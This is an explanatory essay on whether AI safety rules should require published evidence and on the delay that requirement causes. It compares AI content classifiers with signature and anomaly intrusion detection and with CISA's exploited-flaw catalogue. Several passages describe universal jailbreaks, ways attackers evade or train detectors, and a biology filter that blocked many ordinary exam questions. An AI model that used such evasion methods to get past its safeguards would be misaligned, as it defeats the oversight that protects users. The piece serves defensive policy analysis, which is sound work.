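# Requiring published evidence for every AI safety rule, and the delay it causes

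## What the requirement asks for and where the delay comes from

Companies that offer AI models to the public set safety rules, which are standing instructions that block, limit or flag something the model or its user does. A rule can be as narrow as one entry in a filter or as broad as a clause in a company policy. When the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one filter rule sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model. Anthropic meant to stop people who might want help with a biological weapon, but the rule also affected students and doctors. What should a company have to show before it adopts such a rule?

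Under a published-evidence requirement, a safety rule may take effect only once its author can cite a publicly documented attack, harm or study. Outsiders can then look up the source and judge whether it supports the rule. But such evidence takes time to appear, and no rule covers an attack until someone has written it up.

This is an idealised standard that no AI developer or public body appears to apply in full, though several projects apply parts of it. The closest is probably ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2020) asks for a public reference for each technique that an entry attributes to a hacking group, and does not accept leaked or classified material. But ATT&CK only describes attacks and does not block them. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is closer to a filter. It is an open set of more than 400 patterns for detecting attacks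 on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, each rule includes test cases, and individual rules cite entries in the public register of software flaws. Citing a real attack seems to be optional. Trustabl's *Policy index*, another rule collection for agents, pairs every rule with a document that gives its rationale and a threat model, so each rule must be explained but need not cite a past attack.

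### How a filter works and how it fails

Anthropic enforces the Fable 5 biology rule with a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write a "constitution" that separates allowed from blocked content, use it to build training data, and train the classifier on that data.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item it lets through. Moving the boundary to reduce one usually increases the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are very likely harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for cybersecurity requests in Fable 5 than in earlier models.

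Some users also try to defeat the filter. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple public techniques.

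In software security, a zero-day is a software flaw, or an attack on it, that defenders do not yet know about. A new jailbreak is much like a zero-day until defenders learn of it. A published-evidence requirement adds a further period in which defenders know about the attack but are still not allowed to act on it.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence behind a safety rule can be anything from a documented disaster to a worried argument. Four grades cover most cases:

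| Grade | What the rule's author can show | Enough under the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm seen in use | A public report that someone used the attack, and what it did | Yes |
| Published demonstration | A paper, talk or write-up in which researchers made the attack work | Yes |
| Private test result | A finding from the developer's own tests or from a confidential report | Not until someone publishes it |
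| Reasoned threat model | An argument about who could attack, by what means and with what result | No |

The order reflects how easily an outsider can check the evidence, which is not quite the same as how good it is. A careful private test may well be better evidence than a vague press report of an attack.

Anthropic relied on the bottom two grades of evidence for the biology rule. In its launch announcement, it argued that well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with dangerous biological research, and that models had become better at real scientific tasks. It backed the second claim with a test in which several models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic's strongest models, which had no training for the task, beat specialised protein models. The virus variants came from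 Dyno Therapeutics, which had not published them, so outsiders could not repeat the test. Nobody could cite a case of misuse of Fable 5, because the public did not yet have it. Under a strict reading of the requirement, the rule would have stayed switched off, though a lenient reader might count the announcement itself as a published study.

Security catalogues already grade their evidence in similar ways, though the scales do not line up neatly. MITRE sorts the evidence for each ATT&CK technique into four categories:

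- "reported", where public sources describe real use;
- "reported, non-public", where only private sources do, though the public knows the technique exists;
- "underreported", where use is likely but the signs are circumstantial;
- "unreported", where no source of either kind describes real use.

The curators use their discretion for the last two. The "unreported" category can include techniques that professional testers have published, which would count as demonstrations under the published-evidence requirement. A confidential account of a real break-in would not meet the requirement, although MITRE is willing to consider one.

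MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a separate three-level scale for ATLAS, MITRE's sister catalogue for attacks on AI systems. A technique is "feasible" if it works in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it works in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By May 2026 users could filter the catalogue by level (Cunningham, 2026). The levels record how far an attack has progressed but little about who may inspect the evidence, and none of them covers a threat that nobody has yet made work.

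### Why insist on a public source?

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that they will see a notice when the model switches, and that they can report it if the filter wrongly blocked their request. A user can argue that a request falls outside the blocked category, but would find it much harder to argue that the category itself is too wide without a cited attack to compare it with. If there were a citation, the user could reply that the reported attack depended on a particular kind of help that answering the blocked request would not provide.

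A cited attack also helps whoever writes a rule decide roughly how broad to make it. A general concern that someone might misuse biology sets no obvious limit. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and explained that a precise classifier takes time to build. That is surely part of the reason, but the company also had no specific attack on which to base a narrower block.

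The filter blocked many ordinary questions. In June 2026 a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 from high-school biology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older model Claude Opus 4.8 blocked none of the 120. The test was small, and Anthropic probably intended some of the blocks, such as those in virology. The effect was larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article on how the safeguards interfered with independent testing. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, which can be consistent with these results because the blocks fell mostly on a few subjects. Under a published-evidence requirement, whoever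 writes the rule has to justify this disruption before it affects any users.

A company might also block things for its own benefit and call it safety. Fable 5's classifiers cover distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI models. Both blocks may have good safety reasons, but they also hinder competitors, and a user can't tell how much each motive counted. Anthropic at first kept some safeguards invisible to users and apologised for this in June 2026. The blogger thezvi reproduces the statement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

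This is the argument for auditability, the ability of an outsider to trace a rule to its reasons and test whether they hold. Auditability has drawbacks even without any delay. In the same statement, Anthropic conceded that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

Auditability helps expose weak rules as well as excessive ones. ATR publishes its recall, the share of attacks in a test collection that its rules catch. Its recall is 98.0% on one collection of jailbreaks gathered from real use, 1.3% on the academic collection AdvBench, and zero on two other collections. The maintainer, Adam Lin, told Help Net Security that every rule in those evaluations had passed its own tests. A secret filter that missed the same attacks could look sound to outsiders.

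Finally, a source gives people a reason to remove a rule. Filters tend to grow because whoever deletes an entry will get the blame if something goes wrong. If a rule rests on a particular flaw or study, its defenders have to say what still supports it once engineers fix the flaw or other researchers fail to replicate the study. ATT&CK offers a model for recording removals. MITRE takes entries that are no longer useful off the main website but keeps them in the underlying data so it can restore them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release restored a technique, last included nine versions earlier, for delivering malicious phone apps.

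### Where the time goes

The evidence lag is the time between the first use of an attack and the day a rule against it takes effect. Its five parts are discovery, validation, publication, drafting and deployment.

Discovery depends largely on the attacker, who can keep a method working longer by using it sparingly. Validation means reproducing the attack, ruling out a fluke and judging how serious it is.

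The requirement cannot be met until evidence is published, which may never happen. MITRE notes that the public never hears of the vast majority of incidents investigators discover. The older custom in software security was to keep a flaw secret for a few months while the maker prepared a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons instead bind researchers to confidentiality agreements with no end date.

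Drafting time depends on the kind of rule. ATR describes a process in which a language model analyses a new attack and proposes a pattern, which volunteers then review and test. It claims the whole process takes hours. The pattern works like a signature, taken from a known attack and used to recognise it again. Retraining a classifier takes longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting experts and preparing new training data before it narrowed the biology filter in August 2026. That change loosened the filter, but adding a new block would require much the same steps.

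Then the rule has to reach the systems it protects. Microsoft's toolkit for governing AI agents imports ATR's rules every week. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a technique that becomes ready on a random day waits about three months on average for the next update. The date can also vary by product within one company. Anthropic's narrower biology classifier went live in its own apps on August 6, 2026, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

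The following figures are invented, but they show how the stages add up:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 |
| Validation | 10 |
| Publication | 60 |
| Drafting | 14 |
| Deployment | 7 |
| **Total** | **111** |

If the rule's author may rely on private evidence, the 60-day wait for publication is removed and the lag falls to 51 days. Keeping the requirement still allows a smaller reduction. It governs when a rule takes effect, so a developer could draft the rule during the wait and cut the total to 97 days. Neither calculation applies if the researcher has signed an open-ended confidentiality agreement, because the publication stage never ends.

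Accepting private evidence does not shorten the first 20 days, when no defender knows about the attack. Only a rule based on a threat model can be in place before an attack is discovered. Anthropic's biology rule, for example, was in force on the day Fable 5 came out, before anyone outside the company had a chance to misuse the model.

Outsiders can review a developer's evidence without it being published. SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a 2026 proposal called SAFE, from an alliance whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. Companies would report AI incidents in confidence, and the alliance would analyse what failed and publish recommendations, but not all of the evidence behind them.

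### A test for acting early

Acting before publication means that some rules will turn out to be mistakes. A simple test weighs that risk. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm that the rule would be expected to prevent each day if it is, and *C* the daily cost of wrongly blocked requests. Then block early if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter wrongly blocks 2,000 requests a day and that each block costs the user $2 of time. *C* is then $4,000. If the threat is real, attackers would do $100,000 of damage a day and the filter would stop 80% of it, so *H* is $80,000. The break-even probability is 4,000 / 80,000, or 5%. At a probability of 10%, blocking prevents $8,000 of expected harm a day at a cost of $4,000. At 2%, it prevents only $1,600, so the developer should wait.

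The longer the lag, the more this choice matters. At a probability of 10%, each day of waiting loses a net $4,000, or $444,000 over 111 days and $204,000 over 51.

A better filter can also change whether blocking is worthwhile, without new evidence about the threat. Anthropic reports that its August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. If the filter in the example made 85% fewer wrong blocks and still caught as many attacks, *C* would fall to $600 and the break-even probability to 0.75%. Blocking would be worthwhile even at a probability of 2%. But a narrower filter may miss more attacks, which would reduce the gain.

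The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs for a new attack are mostly guesses because there is no history from which to estimate *p*. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same complaint about forecasts of danger from highly advanced AI: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the remark while arguing against waiting for such data. It also points out that companies often keep the relevant evidence to themselves. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Policy writers call the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma".

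*H* is no easier to estimate, because it depends on what attackers could do without the model. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks includes an example built on Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For catastrophic threats, the test becomes extremely sensitive to *p*. If the harm prevented could reach $1 billion a day, the filter in the example breaks even at a probability of four in a million, and nobody can tell a threat with that probability from one ten times less likely.

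*C* is the easiest of the three to measure, but only once the filter is running. Blocked users complain, while a false negative may leave no trace. Running the filter provides much less evidence about *p*. If no attack follows, the filter may have stopped one, or nobody may have attempted one. Traffic records can help distinguish these cases. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to spot new kinds of attack and partly to find requests it had blocked by mistake.

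## Signature and anomaly detection in computer security

Computer security has long had rules that do not depend on a past attack. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning described how a computer system could monitor its users for signs of a break-in. Denning assumed that someone who abuses a system will use it abnormally. For example, an intruder with a stolen password might log in at odd hours or open files that the password's owner never uses. If that assumption holds, a defender can catch the intruder without knowing which flaw or trick let them in.

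Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a model of normal behaviour, whether or not it matches a known attack. In principle it removes most of the evidence lag, because it can work on the first day of a new attack. But most organisations came to rely on signatures, which someone has to write after seeing the attack.

### How an anomaly detector works

In Denning's model, the system keeps audit records, which log who did what to which file or program, and when. From these it builds a statistical profile of each user or program, which might include the number of failed logins in a day, the time between logins or the processor time a program uses. The system compares new activity with the profile and reports an anomaly to a security officer if the difference is too large. It also updates the profile over time, so that a gradual change in someone's work does not keep setting off alarms.

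A hypothetical employee opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the count varies) of 10. A detector might raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average, or 70 files. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, ordinary activity will set off the alarm about once in 740 days. Raising the threshold to 83 files reduces this to roughly one day in 100,000, but an intruder can then bring the day's total to 80 without setting off the alarm. Real employees have deadlines and new projects, so days with very high counts are probably more common than a bell curve predicts.

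Other detectors learn sequences instead of totals. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe one that records a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening or reading a file. During training, the detector stores the short sequences of calls that occur in normal use. Later it compares each sequence with the stored ones and raises an alarm if too many are unfamiliar.

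An attacker can exploit the way an anomaly detector learns. Shmatikov notes that running a small scan of the network every day may train the detector to accept scans as normal.

A published-evidence requirement is poorly suited to anomaly detection. The evidence behind an alarm is a log of one organisation's ordinary activity, which outsiders usually cannot see and which contains no record of an attack. The rule's author could cite a study showing that the method can catch intruders, but a blocked employee would still not know why opening 71 files was suspicious.

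### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

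Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Intruders strike twice a day, and each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000, are intrusive. Let *I* mean that a record belongs to an intrusion and *A* that the detector raises an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

*P*(*I* | *A*) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*A* | *I*) / [*P*(*I*) × *P*(*A* | *I*) + *P*(not *I*) × *P*(*A* | not *I*)]

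Here *P*(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate, the share of intrusive records that set off an alarm. *P*(*A* | not *I*) is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless records that do. Take a detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000:

*P*(*I* | *A*) = (0.00002 × 1) / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

Only about two thirds of the detector's alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, that share falls to about 2% (0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00099998)).

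It may be easier to think in daily counts. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, two of which are intrusions. The same formula then gives these results:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real share of alarms, if the detector catches every intrusion | Real share of alarms, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
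| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

The detection rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. Missing 30% of intrusions lowers the figure in the top row by nine percentage points, while a tenfold increase in false alarms lowers it by fifty.

A computer can easily produce 100 false alarms a day, but a human has to check them. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with this. Research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Staff would therefore probably stop checking a detector at the bottom of the table, even though it catches everything.

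The result depends on how many records each intrusion affects. Someone using a stolen account for a week might affect far more than ten. If each intrusion affected 1,000 records, two thirds of the alarms would be real even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson accepts that the scenario suits quick attacks better than this kind of impersonation.

When Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature-based systems came close to meeting the requirement. But there were few tests, and Axelsson did not conclude whether either method could meet it in everyday use.

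A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. With two real alarms and 100 false ones a day, blocking on every alarm is worthwhile if stopping an intrusion prevents more than 50 times the harm that a wrong block causes. That can be true when the possible harm is extreme, as with Anthropic's biology filter.

Another option is to wait for more signs before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Bayes' rule shows why waiting can help. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a single alarm has a 2% chance of being real. If a second, independent alarm with the same error rates goes off for the same activity, the chance rises to about 95%. In practice, the alarms may well share a cause, such as a new program that behaves oddly in several ways. Waiting also gives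 the intruder more time.

### Why few organisations used anomaly detection

According to figures cited by Gascon, Orfila and Blasco (2011) in *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, only about 10% of businesses using these products wrote their own signatures and used anomaly detection to look for unknown attacks. In about 65% of new installations, administrators used only the signatures the vendor recommended. Gascon and colleagues mainly blame false alarms, but also the work of keeping the model of normal behaviour up to date.

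The network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a fuller explanation in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which asked why machine learning worked well for spam filters and product recommendations but made so little headway in intrusion detection. Part of their answer is that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter is trained on thousands of spam messages as well as ordinary ones, whereas an anomaly detector is usually trained only on normal activity and must then recognise attacks unlike anything in its training data.

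Errors also have worse consequences in security. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson add that network traffic varies enormously even within one organisation, so "normal" may be hard to define. Researchers also had few realistic data sets for testing detectors, partly because real traffic contains private information.

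Their most important point for auditability is what they call the "semantic gap". An anomaly detector reports that some traffic is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether the cause is an attack, a faulty machine or a new employee. A signature match comes with the name of an attack that the operator can look up.

Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep working on machine learning, but recommended choosing a narrow task, stating exactly which threat the detector should catch, and studying why it works when it does. A later review, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the problems persisted. It examined 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every one. The ten mistakes include ignoring the base rate and testing only in the laboratory.

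Wagner and Dean had already shown in 2001 that narrowing the task can help anomaly detection. Their method, as Shmatikov explains it, derives normal behaviour from a program's code instead of its past use. It works out which system calls the program could make, and in what order, and flags anything else. The model allows everything the program can properly do, so it produces no false alarms, but an attacker who sticks to permitted calls will go undetected.

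This kind of rule is also easy to audit, since anyone with the code can check it. A strict published-evidence requirement would still exclude it if nobody had yet attacked the program.

### How a signature works

Making and using a signature takes five steps:

1. A defender captures the attack, either as a malicious file or as a recording of network traffic. It may come from a victim's computer or from a decoy machine set up to attract attackers.
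2. An analyst looks for something that stays the same whenever the attack runs and that rarely occurs in harmless traffic, such as a distinctive stretch of a virus's code.
3. The analyst writes this down as a pattern and tests it on the captured attack and on ordinary traffic.
4. The vendor sends the new rule to its customers as part of an update.
5. The customer's detection system compares each file or connection with its patterns. When one matches, the system records the event, alerts someone or blocks the traffic.

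Much of the research on signatures uses Snort, an open-source network detection system first released in 1998. Snort's update notes list each rule by number and name, such as rule 37627, which covers a memory flaw in Adobe Flash Player. The notes mark that rule and many others as "disabled". A disabled rule stays in the package but does nothing until an administrator turns it on, so defenders can retire a rule without deleting it.

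Attackers can evade a signature by changing the part of the attack it matches. Some viruses alter their own code in every copy. Axelsson points out that vendors also cannot keep signatures secret once they sell the product, so a capable attacker can study them. Jailbreak filters go out of date for similar reasons.

Analysts can make a signature more general to catch these variations. Aickelin, Twycross and Hesketh-Roberts (2007), in *Rule Generalisation in Intrusion Detection Systems using Snort*, loosened the conditions in existing Snort rules and caught variants of attacks that the original rules had missed. Loosening a rule usually causes more false alarms. Under a published-evidence requirement, analysts also have to decide whether the original attack still justifies the loosened rule, since they could in theory cite the same attack for a rule that matches a single worm and for one that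 matches half of all web traffic.

Gascon and colleagues measured how long Snort's rules took to appear by comparing their release dates with the dates on which flaws, patches and attack code became public. Snort's developers generally released a rule within 100 days of a flaw's disclosure, typically after the software maker's patch. Rules and public attack code mostly came out at about the same time. An organisation that installs every patch immediately would gain little from such rules, but patching many large networks takes much longer.

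### How long attacks ran before disclosure

Gascon and colleagues counted time from when a flaw became public, but attackers may have been using it long before. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, tried to measure that earlier period with records from 11 million computers running security software from Symantec, where both worked.

Since February 2008, the software had been logging the programs that these computers downloaded, whether harmless or malicious, so Bilge and Dumitras could search the logs for past attacks. They started with flaws in Windows software that had since become public, and used Symantec's virus descriptions to find out which malicious programs exploited each one. Then they collected those programs' digital fingerprints and looked for the earliest download. If it came before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

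They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before each flaw became public, with a mean of 312 days and a median of about eight months.

These figures are probably too low for the attacks in the sample, because an attack that began before February 2008 would appear to have started later than it did. The sample is also small and incomplete. The method missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about, mostly because the malicious files changed from copy to copy. It also could not include any flaw that was still secret.

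Not all of the 312-day delay can be attributed to a published-evidence requirement. Bilge and Dumitras usually could not tell when the software's maker had learned of a flaw, so their figure combines time when no defender knew about the attack with time when somebody knew and had not yet published. The requirement accounts only for the latter. Bilge and Dumitras also cite earlier research showing that someone had discovered 80% of the flaws disclosed in 2007 more than 30 days before disclosure, so secrecy of at least a month was common.

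Before disclosure, attackers targeted fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers for 15 of the 18 flaws. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw, and the number of different malicious files rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think this happened mainly because other criminals copied methods that had already worked.

The size of the increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. Part of the increase may reflect better counting once signatures existed. It would be surprising if that explained a factor of tens of thousands, though, and there is little doubt that some increase occurred.

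Publication therefore tends to allow a rule at about the same time as it attracts more attackers. Under the requirement, a defender who knows of an attack can't block it while it hits a few chosen targets, and may act only once the method is public and many more people are using it. The small number of early victims limits the harm from waiting, although attackers probably chose them because they had something worth stealing.

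Speed matters most just after a flaw is disclosed. Of the flaws that attackers first exploited after public disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days. A rule that takes 100 days to arrive provides no protection during that period.

### What old signatures catch

Signatures can catch some new attacks, although people often say they cannot. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Snort detected an average of 17% of the 183 attacks that were newer than the rules, and 54% of the other 173, which the rule writers could have known about.

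So the common claim is wrong, but signatures still miss most new attacks. After allowing for how prone the successful rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could avoid them, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%.

An old rule can catch a new attack because attackers reuse parts of earlier attacks. An attack that exploits a new flaw may still request a file that outsiders have no reason to read, or contain the same padding as older attacks. The evidence cited for the rule is then about a different attack from the one the rule catches.

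The 54% detection rate for older attacks means that nearly half got through, even though they were public when the rules came out. Publishing an attack makes it possible to write a rule for it, but the rule may never be written or may not work. Holm tested one product with one rule set, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Rules written for the flaw

A rule can cover many more unseen attacks if its author writes it for the flaw that the attacks exploit. Suppose a server program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user name and fails to check the length. An attacker sends a much longer name with malicious code inside it. A signature for this attack would look for a piece of the code, and the attacker could avoid it by rewriting the code. A rule for the flaw would block any user name longer than 64 bytes. Every attack that overruns this memory, including those nobody has written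 yet, has to send a name that long, and ordinary users almost never do.

Wang, Guo and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a system on this principle and described it in *Shield* (2004). Their filters ran on the vulnerable computer, tracked the messages between a program and the network, and blocked any message that would have triggered the flaw. They intended the filters to protect computers after a flaw was disclosed but before the patch was installed. Administrators often put off installing patches because a patch can break other software.

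Such a filter could have blocked the Slammer worm. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its database software in July 2002. In January 2003, Slammer used the flaw to infect at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. That was too fast for anyone to capture the worm and write a signature, but defenders had had six months since the patch to write a filter for the flaw.

Later researchers automated part of the work. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) took a vulnerable program and a single example of an attack, then analysed the program automatically to work out which other inputs would trigger the same flaw.

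Some of the rules that Snort's developers wrote also covered later attacks. In *Zero day attack protection*, a message to a Snort mailing list, Esler (2013) wrote that researchers at Sourcefire, which then maintained the official rules, "quite often" found that an existing rule already covered a new threat. They called this "prior coverage" and just added a reference to the old rule. When a user asked for examples, Esler (2013) pointed to the company's post about CVE-2013-3897, a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers exploited before its disclosure. This is the vendor's own account, and Holm's results suggest that such successes were the exception.

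A published-evidence requirement causes much less delay for rules of this kind. One public description of a flaw can support a rule against every attack that uses the flaw, and outsiders can still check the rule against the description. But this works only if the description counts as evidence. If only attacks seen in use counted, as they do for the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, defenders would have had to wait for the Slammer worm to attack before adopting a rule against it.

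It is less clear how well this would work for AI models. A jailbreak rarely depends on anything as definite as a missing length check, so it is hard to state a condition that every jailbreak of a given kind must meet.

### How current products combine the methods

Researchers proposed combining signatures with anomaly detection as early as 1988, according to Axelsson. Security products in 2025 and 2026 generally combine the two, and many add classifiers trained on large collections of harmful and harmless examples.

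Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, blocks files that match known threats, uses machine learning to judge unfamiliar ones, and watches how programs behave as they run. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can also hold a suspicious new file while Microsoft's servers analyse it. The hold lasts up to ten seconds by default, and administrators can extend this to a minute. Holding a harmless file by mistake delays the user by a few seconds, so Microsoft needs much less evidence for a hold than for a permanent block.

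A security system can also use how common a file is as evidence. Bilge and Dumitras point out that the files in zero-day attacks are usually rare, so giving rare files a lower reputation score can make these attacks less effective. But new harmless software is also rare, so the same low score may hurt its makers.

Cisco, which bought Sourcefire in 2013, added a machine-learning component called SnortML to Snort in 2024. SnortML first covered SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input. It learns from examples of such attacks and of normal requests, and can then recognise an attack of the same type on an undisclosed flaw. This is close to what Sommer and Paxson recommended, because the task is narrow and the system has examples of what it should find.

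Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 work in a broadly similar way. Someone writing such a rule could cite published attacks of the same type, but no single source would explain each block. An outsider would need to test the classifier on examples, as seconds0 did.

A rule based on good evidence about an attack can still be unsafe to install. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to detect a technique it had recently seen in real attacks. A defect in the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. This slightly lengthens the evidence lag for most customers, but a faulty rule does far less damage.

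## Catalogues that list only attacks seen in use

Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists a software flaw only after someone has used it in an attack. CISA sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, and they have to fix each listed flaw by a deadline. KEV is therefore a working example of a rule that applies only after there is evidence of an attack, and researchers have measured some of the downsides of waiting for that evidence.

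### What CISA accepts as evidence

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing:

1. The flaw has a CVE identifier, which is its number in the public register of known software flaws.
2. Reliable evidence shows that an attacker has exploited it "in the wild", meaning outside research and testing.
3. Agencies have a clear remedy, usually an update from the software's maker. If no update exists, CISA can tell them to take the product off their networks.

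CISA counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. Malicious code run against a decoy machine counts, because the attacker meant it to work. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does published code that demonstrates an attack. CISA accepts only the top one of the four grades of evidence, which run from harm seen in use down to a reasoned threat model.

But the evidence need not be public. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes the catalogue as limited to publicly confirmed exploitation, which is narrower than CISA's own account. According to *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, CISA gets most of its information directly from security companies, researchers and partners, and meets them to discuss it. CISA also lists flaws it finds while responding to break-ins. It checks the original sources behind press reports and academic papers,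 and leaves a flaw out if it does not consider the information "100% accurate".

CISA accepts private evidence, so it does not have to wait for publication, and it says it lists a flaw within 24 hours of having evidence. This makes the listings harder to audit, because an agency can confirm that the flaw and the remedy exist but often has to trust CISA about the attack. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) complain in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that KEV and similar lists do not show when anyone observed the attacks or how long they went on.

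CISA rarely removes a flaw from the catalogue. It does so only if the maker's update causes worse problems than the flaw, and it lists the flaw again once the maker has corrected the update. Keeping old flaws listed is reasonable for software, since they stay dangerous on any machine that nobody has patched.

### What a listing sets in motion

The 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

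The catalogue's main benefit is that it helps companies choose which flaws to fix first. This matters a lot because no company fixes them all. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies, in which the median share of open flaws fixed in a month was 15.5%. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in the catalogue on December 5, 2026, about 0.6% of the more than 318,000 published flaws. But the catalogue is growing quickly. CISA added 324 flaws in 2026 up to November 27, 45% more than in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

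Such a short list leaves out many attacked flaws. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) combined several open catalogues with other public sightings and found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws, when CISA's catalogue had 1,766 entries. Some of the other sources probably accept weaker evidence, so CISA may not have missed all the rest.

On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) announced a directive, BOD 26-04, and warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Agencies must follow its timelines from December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services. CISA was already setting short deadlines before then, and Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports four flaws that it listed on November 20 with a deadline of November 23.

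The new deadlines depend on whether CISA has listed the flaw and on three other questions. Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network? Can an attacker reliably automate the attack? Would the attack give total control of the software or only partial control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which pair up like this:

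| Publicly reachable? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not listed | Deadline if listed |
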